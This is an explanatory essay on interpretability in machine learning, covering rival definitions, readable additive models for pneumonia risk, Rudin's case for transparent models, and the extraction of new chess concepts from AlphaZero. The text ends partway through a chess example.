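# Interpretability as the extraction of knowledge from machine learning models, and the demand for explained predictions

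## What it means to interpret a machine learning model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that finds out what a model has learned and puts it in a form people can use. A model that predicts well may have learned something about its subject that nobody knew, or something false that happened to help on the examples at hand. A model can score well on accuracy in either case, so researchers have built other methods to examine what it has learned.

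A model here is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction, such as the probability of death within the year. Each individual input, such as age, is called a feature. The function also contains adjustable numbers called parameters, which training sets so that the predictions come as close as possible to the known answers in a collection of examples. In symbols, training minimises the error L(f(x; θ), y) over the parameters θ, where f is the function, x the input and y the true answer. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) point out in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that Newton's law of gravity is also a model by this description. It has one free parameter, the gravitational constant, which physicists set by measurement. A deep neural network, which passes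 its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, may have millions or billions of parameters.

That size makes the network a black box. People can see what goes in and what comes out, but they cannot follow how the network gets from one to the other, even if nothing about it is secret. Gambhir and colleagues compare it to a pseudo-random number generator: anyone can read the code, but in practice nobody can work out the output by reading it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies the term to proprietary models. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again after release. A company can end the secrecy by publishing its code, but this does not make a large network any easier to follow.

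Researchers disagree about how opaque machine learning models still are. Anthropic's interpretability team writes of large language models on its research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". For years the team's main aim was a full account of the mechanisms inside such networks. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved much of its effort to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is far more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents his working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons (the small computing units of a network) in models with up to trillions of parameters. Part of the evidence comes from an older image network, InceptionV1. Almost none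 of the neurons in its last layer made sense to researchers, but 99 to 100 per cent of them did after ordinary changes to the design, with the same size and training data. Even if the hypothesis holds, labelling every neuron would not explain how thousands of them combine in any one prediction.

### A definition in two wordings

The definition that fits this work best comes from Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019). In *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, they define interpretable machine learning as "the extraction of relevant knowledge from a machine-learning model", where the knowledge concerns relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". They consider knowledge relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem that audience has chosen.

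They published that wording in October 2019. Nine months earlier, their preprint, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues' *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), had given a narrower definition: the use of models to extract "relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". Under the preprint's definition, a model is an instrument for studying something else, and its mistakes are only a nuisance. Yet people also interpret models to catch their mistakes. One of the preprint's own examples is an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race, which is a question about the classifier itself. The October wording covers this case more naturally than the preprint's does. It also resolves a puzzle about the word "knowledge", since a false rule is not knowledge but the fact that a model follows it is.

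The longer wording is risky because its two halves need different evidence. For a model that forecasts tomorrow's rain, "This model raises the chance of rain when the ground is wet in the evening" is a claim about the model, and an analyst can settle it by examining the model. "Wet ground brings rain" is a claim about the weather. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that scientists move too easily from the first kind of claim to the second. Scientists judge a model by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation by comparing it with the model. Even perfect results on both would not show how the phenomenon itself works. Oh and Jin accept such findings as candidate hypotheses, provided that theory or experiment outside the model supports them. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation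 to Insight*, object more bluntly that interpretability is about the model and not the world.

### Three tests of an interpretation

Murdoch and colleagues judge an interpretation by three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model's predictions match the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation matches what the model has learned. Relevance is whether the interpretation gives its audience insight into their question.

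An interpretation can fail for lack of predictive accuracy even when an analyst reads the model's rules correctly and explains them clearly. Suppose a farmer has a model that forecasts rain from air pressure, humidity and whether the ground is wet in the evening, but somebody fitted it to a single dry summer. By autumn its forecasts are no better than a coin toss, and the farmer learns from the analyst only how the model makes bad forecasts.

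Now suppose the model is refitted to twenty years of weather, so that its forecasts are good, and that it uses pressure but gives humidity no weight. Pressure and humidity tend to move together in this region, so an analyst who looks only at the forecasts could write a simple rule about humidity that reproduces nearly all of them. The farmer would find the rule clear and usable, but it would fail on descriptive accuracy because the model doesn't use humidity. Relevance fails if the analyst instead reports every parameter correctly to a farmer who wants to know whether to cut hay tomorrow.

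The humidity mistake has a serious counterpart in the courts. Most models of reoffending, Rudin writes, depend on age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Both features correlate with race in the data that Rudin has examined. Someone could therefore claim that a model predicts an arrest because the person is black, and this explanation would match the model's predictions fairly well while describing a calculation that the model never performs. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it fitted a simple formula including race to the scores from COMPAS. Because COMPAS is secret, Rudin can only argue that it may not use race, and neither side can check the model itself.

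One standard measure of predictive accuracy, common in medicine, is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. With three ill people and four healthy ones, there are twelve pairs of one ill and one healthy person, and a model that ranks ten of them correctly has an AUROC of 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every risk that the model reports would leave it unchanged but make the stated risks badly wrong. A high AUROC also does not show which information the model's predictions depend on. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that accuracy and AUC (another name for the same kind of measure) "offer little assurance"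 that a model behaves acceptably.

Any such score means little if researchers compute it on the training examples. Gambhir and colleagues give the extreme case of a look-up table that stores each training example with its answer, so it is perfect on those examples but useless on any others. Medical researchers therefore test on a held-out cohort, a group of people whose data played no part in building the model or choosing its features. It is easy to let the test data influence the choice of features by mistake. Suppose a team searches thousands of blood proteins for the ten that best track a disease across all its patients, and only afterwards sets some patients aside for the test. Those patients' data have already helped to pick the proteins, so the score will be too high.

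Murdoch and colleagues add that the test group must resemble the people the model is meant for, since results from one hospital's patients may not carry over to another's. They also want the model to be stable. If retraining it on slightly fewer examples changes it dramatically, they advise against interpreting it.

A model can pass every one of these checks and still mislead a person who acts on it. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of wet ground, which helps predict tomorrow's weather because today's weather both wets the ground and affects what comes next. Today's weather is a confounder, a third factor that produces an association between two things when neither causes the other. Hosing down a field would therefore not bring rain. Interpretation methods cannot expose this error by themselves because, as Murdoch and colleagues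 explain, they were not designed to distinguish causal relationships from other ones. They can suggest possible causes, which scientists then test by experiment or with the statistical methods of causal inference.

### Transparent models and post hoc explanations

There are two ways to interpret a machine learning model. One is to build a transparent model, simple enough for a person to read directly. The other is to train whatever model predicts best and then apply a separate method to it, which produces a post hoc explanation.

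Murdoch and colleagues describe a transparent model for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Its makers ran an algorithm on the records of 12,586 patients to find if-then rules that predict a stroke within a year of diagnosis. The resulting model has seven rules, predicts about as well as its competitors, and is simple enough for a doctor to work through mentally. Murdoch and colleagues note as a weakness that the rules can change a good deal when the algorithm is run again. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how this particular tool reaches its answer, but it matters a great deal to someone who hopes to learn what causes strokes, because a rule that changes with the sample is poor evidence about the disease.

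Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency: whether a person could work through the whole model in reasonable time, whether each part of it has an intuitive meaning, and whether anyone understands how the training procedure behaves. A long enough list of rules lacks the first kind even if every rule is easy to understand, and Lipton suggests that a very large linear model (a weighted sum of features) may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A linear model's weights can also be misleading. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

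Post hoc explanations include scores for each feature, pictures, sentences, and sets of similar past cases. Murdoch and colleagues describe a study of the macaque visual system in which neuroscientists trained networks to predict how individual brain cells respond to images. The networks predicted well but did not directly show what the cells respond to, so the team searched for the image that would maximize a cell's predicted response. Because different networks might have yielded different images, making any one image hard to trust, the team fitted 18 models and looked for an image that was consistent across them.

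Post hoc interpretation leaves a model's predictions unchanged but adds a second source of error. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, note that a discovery made this way holds up only if the model captures the data and the later analysis captures the model. Rudin goes further and argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, users have no warning of when it is wrong. This argument is persuasive against explanations that imitate a whole model with a simpler one, but weaker against partial statements about a model. For example, Rudin reports that COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current charge is. That fact couldn't replace the model, but a judge would badly want to know it. Rudin prefers transparent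 models for high-stakes decisions and denies that they have to be less accurate.

Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model gave a loan application a low score. A global explanation covers the model's general behaviour, such as which features count most across all applicants. Both routes can produce either kind: the stroke list as a whole is a global explanation, and the single rule that applied to a given patient is a local one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that local explanations suit people who need a decision justified, and global ones suit scientists and those looking for bias. Drawing global conclusions from local explanations is risky. Murdoch and colleagues caution that local explanations often fail to show how the whole model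 behaves when nobody can inspect enough of them, and Lipton observes that a map of the pixels that matter for one image may change greatly when a single pixel moves.

### Rival definitions

No definition of interpretability is generally accepted, partly because there is no simple way to measure how interpretable a model is. A prediction can be scored against the true answer, but Molnar and colleagues point out that there is no true explanation to score an explanation against. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) starts with the usual training problem, minimise L(f(z; θ), y), and adds the condition that f be interpretable to some person h. How to define that condition formally "remains an open question".

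Lipton argues that the word "interpretability" covers several ideas, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which idea they mean and show that the model satisfies it. Doshi-Velez and Kim give a single definition, the ability to explain or present something in terms a human understands, but their account of when interpretability is needed is more useful. They trace the need to an incomplete statement of the problem. For example, a clinical system may be designed to lower cholesterol but ignore whether patients will keep taking the drug, and a lender may want fairness but have no formula for it. Such incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which people can measure and reason about. Sorting letters by postal code needs no explanation, because the problem is well understood and long use has shown that the machines work.

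Allen and colleagues define the field most broadly, as producing "human-understandable insights into data, the learned model, or the model output". They include methods that make no predictions, such as the clustering of gene activity that revealed subtypes of breast cancer in 2000. Murdoch and colleagues had warned that interpretation in its most general sense hardly differs from data science and applied statistics, and a definition that includes every method for finding groups in data comes close to that.

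In physics, Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for the structure of a model, meaning whether a person can see how its outputs depend on its inputs, and "explainability" for linking what the model contains to existing knowledge of the subject. Newton's law would be just as interpretable with a different value for the gravitational constant. The formulas that cosmologists use for the density of dark matter around galaxies are interpretable because their form is simple and the effect of each parameter is clear, but they are only partly explainable because nobody can derive their particular shape. The distinction is real, but other writers draw it differently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature. Some authors, like the physicists, treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability. Others hold that an explainable model is always interpretable, while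 an interpretable one may still yield no valid explanation. A third group uses the words interchangeably.

From here on, "interpretability" means what Murdoch and colleagues meant by it in their published version, and it includes what the physicists call explainability. The definition covers both the scientist who hopes to learn from a model and the auditor who suspects it. It has no numerical measure of relevance, so whether an interpretation succeeds depends partly on the audience it is for. "Feature" always means an input, and "concept" means a pattern inside a network that stands for something nameable, such as a plan in chess.

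### Why people ask for it

Lipton finds that the various demands for interpretability arise when a model's test score leaves out something that matters when the model is used. The missing element varies with the person asking for interpretability.

- **Discovery.** Scientists hope to find in a model some relationship in their subject that they had not noticed in the data.
- **Choosing between models.** An engineer with two models of similar accuracy wants to know which of them relies on cues that will still hold elsewhere.
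- **Working through an interface.** Someone who uses a model through a screen needs a sense of how its output will move when the inputs change.
- **Trust.** Doctors and others who must act on a prediction want grounds for relying on it, although Lipton remarks that if trust meant only confidence in performance, a sufficiently accurate model would already have earned it.
- **Contesting a decision.** A person whom a model has turned down needs reasons specific enough to prove false, and a way to get the decision changed when they are.

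## Choosing a pneumonia risk model by reading it

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one of the project's datasets, they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a long-established method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

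The problem first appeared in a less accurate method that produced if-then rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. But a doctor who used the rule to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that had kept the death rate low. Testing on held-out patients could not have exposed this problem, because hospitals had treated the asthmatic patients in the test group just as intensively, so a model that predicted a low risk for them would have scored better.

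The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. They worried more about what else the networks might have learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received prompt and aggressive care, in which case a network might recommend sending them home too, and nobody could inspect the network to check. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but a person could find the model's weight on asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive.

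### A sum of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that is almost as easy to read as logistic regression but much more flexible. It is an additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. For a patient with features x₁, x₂ and so on, and a probability of death p, it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

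The left side is the log odds of death, and β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives points for one feature, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ gives points for a pair of features, such as age and cancer, and people can view it as a heat map. In logistic regression every fⱼ is a straight line, so the log odds can only rise or fall steadily with age. The additive model's curves can take any shape, and a person can still plot and inspect each one.

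The curves come from boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Here each tree uses only one feature, so adding up all the trees for age gives the age curve. After fitting these curves, the algorithm ranks every pair of features by how much of the remaining error the pair could explain. Repeated tests on parts of the training data determine how many pairs to keep. The 46 features formed 1,035 pairs, of which the pneumonia model kept ten. Caruana and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and used their spread to draw error bars around each curve.

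Every curve averages zero across the training patients, so the points show how much a feature raises or lowers a patient's risk relative to the average. About one patient in ten died, so the baseline is roughly −2.2. A body temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point. For a patient who is otherwise average, one extra point brings the total to −1.2, and since 1/(1 + e^1.2) is 0.23, the predicted risk of death rises from 10 to 23 per cent. Age has a smaller effect, subtracting about 0.27 points for patients under 50 and adding about 0.35 for those aged 86.

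Reading the curves also exposed oddities in the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which led the team to discover that the dataset contained no rates in that range. Apparently whoever compiled the records had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

The new model had learned the asthma pattern too. A person can repair it by deleting the asthma curve, so that asthma no longer changes the predicted risk, or by redrawing the curve so that asthma raises the risk. Because the curve averages zero, deleting it does not push the predictions as a whole up or down. Deleting the curve is also safer than dropping asthma from the data and refitting the model, because refitting changes the curves of any correlated features, and wheezing or chronic lung disease might then take over some of asthma's misleading effect. The records cover only hospital patients, so neither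 repair shows how dangerous pneumonia is for an asthmatic person who stays at home. A doctor has to supply that number from another source.

Two more curves looked suspicious. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions also received earlier and more aggressive treatment, and they advise investigating before editing the curves.

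The dataset held 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They ran a second comparison on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, using 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 features.

| Model | AUROC, death from pneumonia | AUROC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
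| Random forests (averaged decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs had the highest AUROC on pneumonia, although the best and worst models differed by less than 0.015. Much of its lead over logistic regression came from letting the curves take any shape. When the team cut age and the other continuous features into bands that medical experts had defined for the earlier project, the additive model's AUROC fell by about 0.01. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model had gained most of that improvement.

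The readmission model is harder to call readable because it has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to work through in reasonable time. Caruana and colleagues therefore explained it one patient at a time, listing the terms that added most to that person's risk. For a patient with a predicted 93 per cent chance of readmission, the list began with 40 hospital visits in all and 19 inpatient stays in the previous twelve months.

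### Jumps at round numbers

The asthma curve was a fault in a tool for deciding admissions, but it also suggested how much good intensive care was doing. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of inference into a method in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, which first circulated as *Death by Round Numbers*. They assume that the danger from failing kidneys or falling blood pressure changes smoothly, so if the death rate jumps at a round number, doctors have probably been using that number to decide whom to treat.

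The team fitted an open-source version of the tree-based additive model, called the explainable boosting machine (EBM), and searched its curves for sudden jumps and for places where a rising curve began to fall. They tested a jump by replacing it with a straight slope and measuring how much worse the model then fitted the recorded deaths. A rising curve would begin to fall if the sickest patients received a treatment that the moderately sick did not. The team ignored dips, which usually mark the healthy range.

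In the 1980s pneumonia records, risk rose abruptly once systolic blood pressure fell below 80. High blood creatinine is a sign of kidney trouble, yet patients above 5 mg/dL were more likely to survive. The team then compared three sets of intensive care records from one hospital, collected over three decades. Some jumps in risk had faded, including those at ages 50, 55 and 60, but the one at 80 remained. In all three sets, patients with sodium levels above 155 mEq/L had a lower risk than patients at 145, the upper edge of the healthy range. In the newest set, doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients above about 150. The creatinine anomaly had grown stronger, with risk now peaking between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then dropping. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6.

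If a treatment lowers the sickest patients' risk below that of less ill patients, more of the less ill might benefit from it. Lengerich and colleagues see this as a reason to re-examine the thresholds, but say only prospective studies could establish the cause. A jump can also have other explanations. Caruana and colleagues had found small jumps in pneumonia risk at ages 67 and 86, and thought the first might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second might be an artefact of the model.

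Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that such detail makes modern additive models hard to use, because their curves and heat maps are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or compare with existing knowledge. Koike's alternative is a sum of simple hills and valleys, each over a pair of features. With 15 of these, the typical error in predicting bicycle hire was 66, compared with 49 for an EBM that included feature pairs and 100 for one that did not. A doctor who has to approve a model might well accept that loss of accuracy. However, a smooth hill could not have revealed a jump at a blood pressure of 80, and Lengerich and colleagues chose trees because smoother models miss such jumps. How much detail is useful depends on whether the reader wants to check the model or learn from it.

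### Rudin's argument that transparency need not cost accuracy

The researchers of the 1990s gave up some accuracy to get a model they could read. Rudin argues that people seldom have to make this trade. For many datasets, a large number of models predict almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin uses "Rashomon set" for the models whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read.

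*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives another reason to expect large sets of similarly accurate models. Illness, crime and equipment failure are noisy, so two cases with identical features can turn out differently. Complicated models fit this randomness in the training data and do worse on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler models, many of which score about the same. The mathematical version treats models as points in a space, with similar models close together. A large enough ball of accurate but complicated models will usually also contain a simpler one, just as there are smoother curves close to a wavy one.

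Rudin's main example is again COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules that does the same job. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

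share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, for example, it adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error.

Rudin also draws a practical argument from work on New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models, however, helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a transparent model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task.

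Rudin acknowledges that finding a good simple model, even when one exists, can be computationally hard and can take a good deal of expert time. The Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit equally well, also creates a problem for scientists who read a model to learn about its subject, because any one model gives only one of many possible accounts. Breiman made this objection to statisticians who drew conclusions about nature from a single fitted model, and Rudin agrees. To find out which features matter in the world, she recommends comparing many good models, or matching cases that are nearly identical except in the feature of interest.

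Benchmark evidence for the accuracy claim is mixed, even on tabular data, where each column is a meaningful feature such as age. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model that includes pairs of features. It ranked in the top third of about 30 methods across 300 datasets. When whole regions were cut out of the training data in 40 datasets, it lost less accuracy in those regions than LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method. But the model starts with a surface for every possible pair of features, so a reader has far more to inspect than the ten pairs in the pneumonia model.

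Other comparisons favour black boxes. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods by the Elo system, which turns wins and losses into a score, as in chess. The best version of EBM scored 1292, LightGBM 1532 and the top neural network 1569. On the usual Elo scale, LightGBM's 240-point lead over EBM means winning about four comparisons in five, though possibly by tiny margins. *TabTune* (2025) gives an idea of the margins for the newest black boxes, tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance for use on many different tables. They typically gain 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy over boosted trees. Transparent models therefore do seem to be modestly less accurate on tables on average, contrary to what Rudin wrote in 2018. The average may not hold for a particular dataset, though, and on the pneumonia data the additive model beat both kinds of tree ensemble.

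### Images, text and sequences

Rudin's argument is weakest for images, text and other raw sequences, such as sound recordings. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in these problems, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason. A single pixel, unlike a patient's age, means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. This second reason covers more cases, because it also applies to noisy problems with pixel inputs, such as predicting from a chest X-ray who will survive pneumonia.

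Rudin responds with networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and add up the similarities. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training set. These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. A person can follow the final sum and look at the matching parts, but a neural network still computes the similarities, which is much harder to follow.

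When a black box remains in use, people can still try to understand the concepts inside it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is easier in more capable models. The researchers extracted concepts from each of six vision models with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active concepts out of thousands of possible ones. Participants studied images that strongly activated a concept, then either clicked where they expected the concept to appear in a new image or described it in words. The analysis used 13,400 responses from 377 people.

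On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a model trained in the conventional way on labelled images scored 86. Four foundation models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. No measure of interpretability correlated significantly with how well the six models classified images, divided them into regions or grouped the parts of an object. With only six models, however, a correlation needed a magnitude above about 0.8 to be significant, and several were clearly negative, the strongest at −0.77. More capable models may therefore be somewhat harder to understand, and the results give no reason to expect them to be easier. Concepts were easier to understand when their activity was concentrated in a small part of the image. People felt most confident about the model whose concepts they located least accurately.

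### Using a black box to design a readable model

Choosing a transparent model does not rule out using a black box along the way. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used one to improve a Cox model, a standard tool in medicine for predicting when an event will happen. In a Cox model, a patient's rate of falling at time t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline rate that all patients share and each β is the weight on one feature. A doctor can read the weights, but somebody first has to choose the features, decide which of them need curves instead of straight lines, and pick out the pairs that interact. With hundreds of features, this is difficult to do well by hand.

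The study used the health records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland, of whom 8,489 had a fall or a related injury within a year. Yan and Tsaftaris trained a random survival forest, a black box made of many decision trees. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its features, to find which features the forest relied on, and turned the results into recommendations for the Cox model. The method dropped 15 of the 59 features, recommended curves for age, frailty, body mass index and the deprivation of the patient's area, and added four interactions, such as age with osteoporosis. Rudin's complaint that post hoc explanations can misdescribe the black box largely does not apply here, because a wrong explanation would lead to a poor recommendation, and the researchers can test the resulting Cox model directly.

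They measured accuracy by concordance, which resembles AUROC but takes time into account. Concordance is the chance that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who falls first.

| Starting features | Concordance, original Cox model | Concordance, redesigned | Parameters, original | Parameters, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.715 | 0.719 | 73 | 70 |
| 409 | 0.713 | 0.722 | 423 | 129 |

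The gain with 59 features is very small. A difference of 0.004 means that the redesigned model puts about four more pairs of patients in every thousand in the right order (95 per cent confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007). With 409 features the gain is nine pairs in a thousand and, more usefully, the model needs less than a third as many parameters. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out as widely as they should be, also improved from 0.846 to 0.952. Yan and Tsaftaris obtained these figures from a fifth of the same Lothian records, which they had kept out of training, so the falls model has not yet been tested on patients from another region.

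## Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Doctors knew things about asthma that were not in the records, so they could tell that the pneumonia models were misleading about it. In chess, programs have outplayed the best people for about two decades, so an odd pattern inside one may well be a good idea that people have missed. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas from the program AlphaZero and teach them to four of the world's best players. They had first described the work in a longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

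Schut and colleagues use H for what humans know and M for what a machine has learned. Most interpretability research looks for the overlap, for example by checking whether a network has learned a concept that already has a name. Schut and colleagues wanted M − H, the part that only the machine has, which in their view includes new ways of combining familiar ideas. Their example comes from the 2016 Go match in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. The program had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

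AlphaZero is a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Its neural network takes a position and returns an estimate of the game's result and a probability for each possible move. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these numbers to explore promising sequences of moves and replies before it chooses a move.

### Concepts as directions in a network

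When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, represented by a second list of the same length, v. Multiplying each number in z by the matching number in v and adding up the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the position. Researchers have found many familiar concepts in networks this way, but the method would miss any concept that a network stores in a more complicated form.

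The usual way to find such a direction is to collect labelled examples, such as positions with and without a particular pawn structure. Nobody can label examples of an idea that nobody has had, so the team took its examples from AlphaZero's search. They assumed that a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves, has at least one concept behind it, and that this concept is more strongly present along the line of play that AlphaZero chose than along a line that it rejected. For each plan they solved this problem:

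minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for all t ≤ T

Here zₜ⁺ is the layer's output after t moves of the chosen line, zₜ⁻ is its output at the same depth in a rejected line, and T is the length of the line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Minimising it pushes most of them to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the layer's numbers. A v of all zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a usable version needs a margin between the two sides. The problem is convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

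Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (1, 5, 3) on the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) satisfies the condition because 2 is greater than 1, but so does (0, 0, −1), because −1 is greater than −3. One comparison isn't enough to tell which direction explains the choice, so the team compared each chosen line with several rejected ones, which branched off at the first move, the second move and so on. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between those might be arbitrary. When a plan seemed designed to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

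Schut and colleagues looked for advanced ideas only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, selected different moves. To decide which layers to search, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions that each layer's outputs covered. They chose layer 19, where the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. They also chose layer 23, which helps to select the move, where the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. These surpluses of 3 to 5 per cent are consistent with AlphaZero having extra concepts, but they don't show that any of the extra directions is useful.

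*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers. The deeper layers therefore seem worth searching for unfamiliar concepts, although accuracy could also fall there because the network is converting its analysis into a choice of move.

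### Keeping the concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To remove them, the team first tested whether another network could learn from each direction. They collected prototypes, which are other positions where AlphaZero's chosen line satisfies the same inequalities, and split them randomly into a training set and a test set. The student network was a version of AlphaZero from partway through training, which chose the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. The team trained the student to imitate the finished program's move probabilities on the training set, then measured how often the two chose the same move on the test set.

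As a control, they trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The prototypes worked much better. After 50 passes through a small set of them, the student played the test positions at a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training to reach. But training on prototypes also improved the student's play on random positions more than training on random positions did, so part of the benefit was not specific to the concept. This teaching test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

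The other filter tested for novelty. The team tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, however many main directions they used. This removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates. Because the test compares only games, it could count an idea as novel when people know it but rarely get the chance to play it.

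### Why AlphaZero moved its queen away from the attack

In one prototype of a concept that passed both filters, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5).

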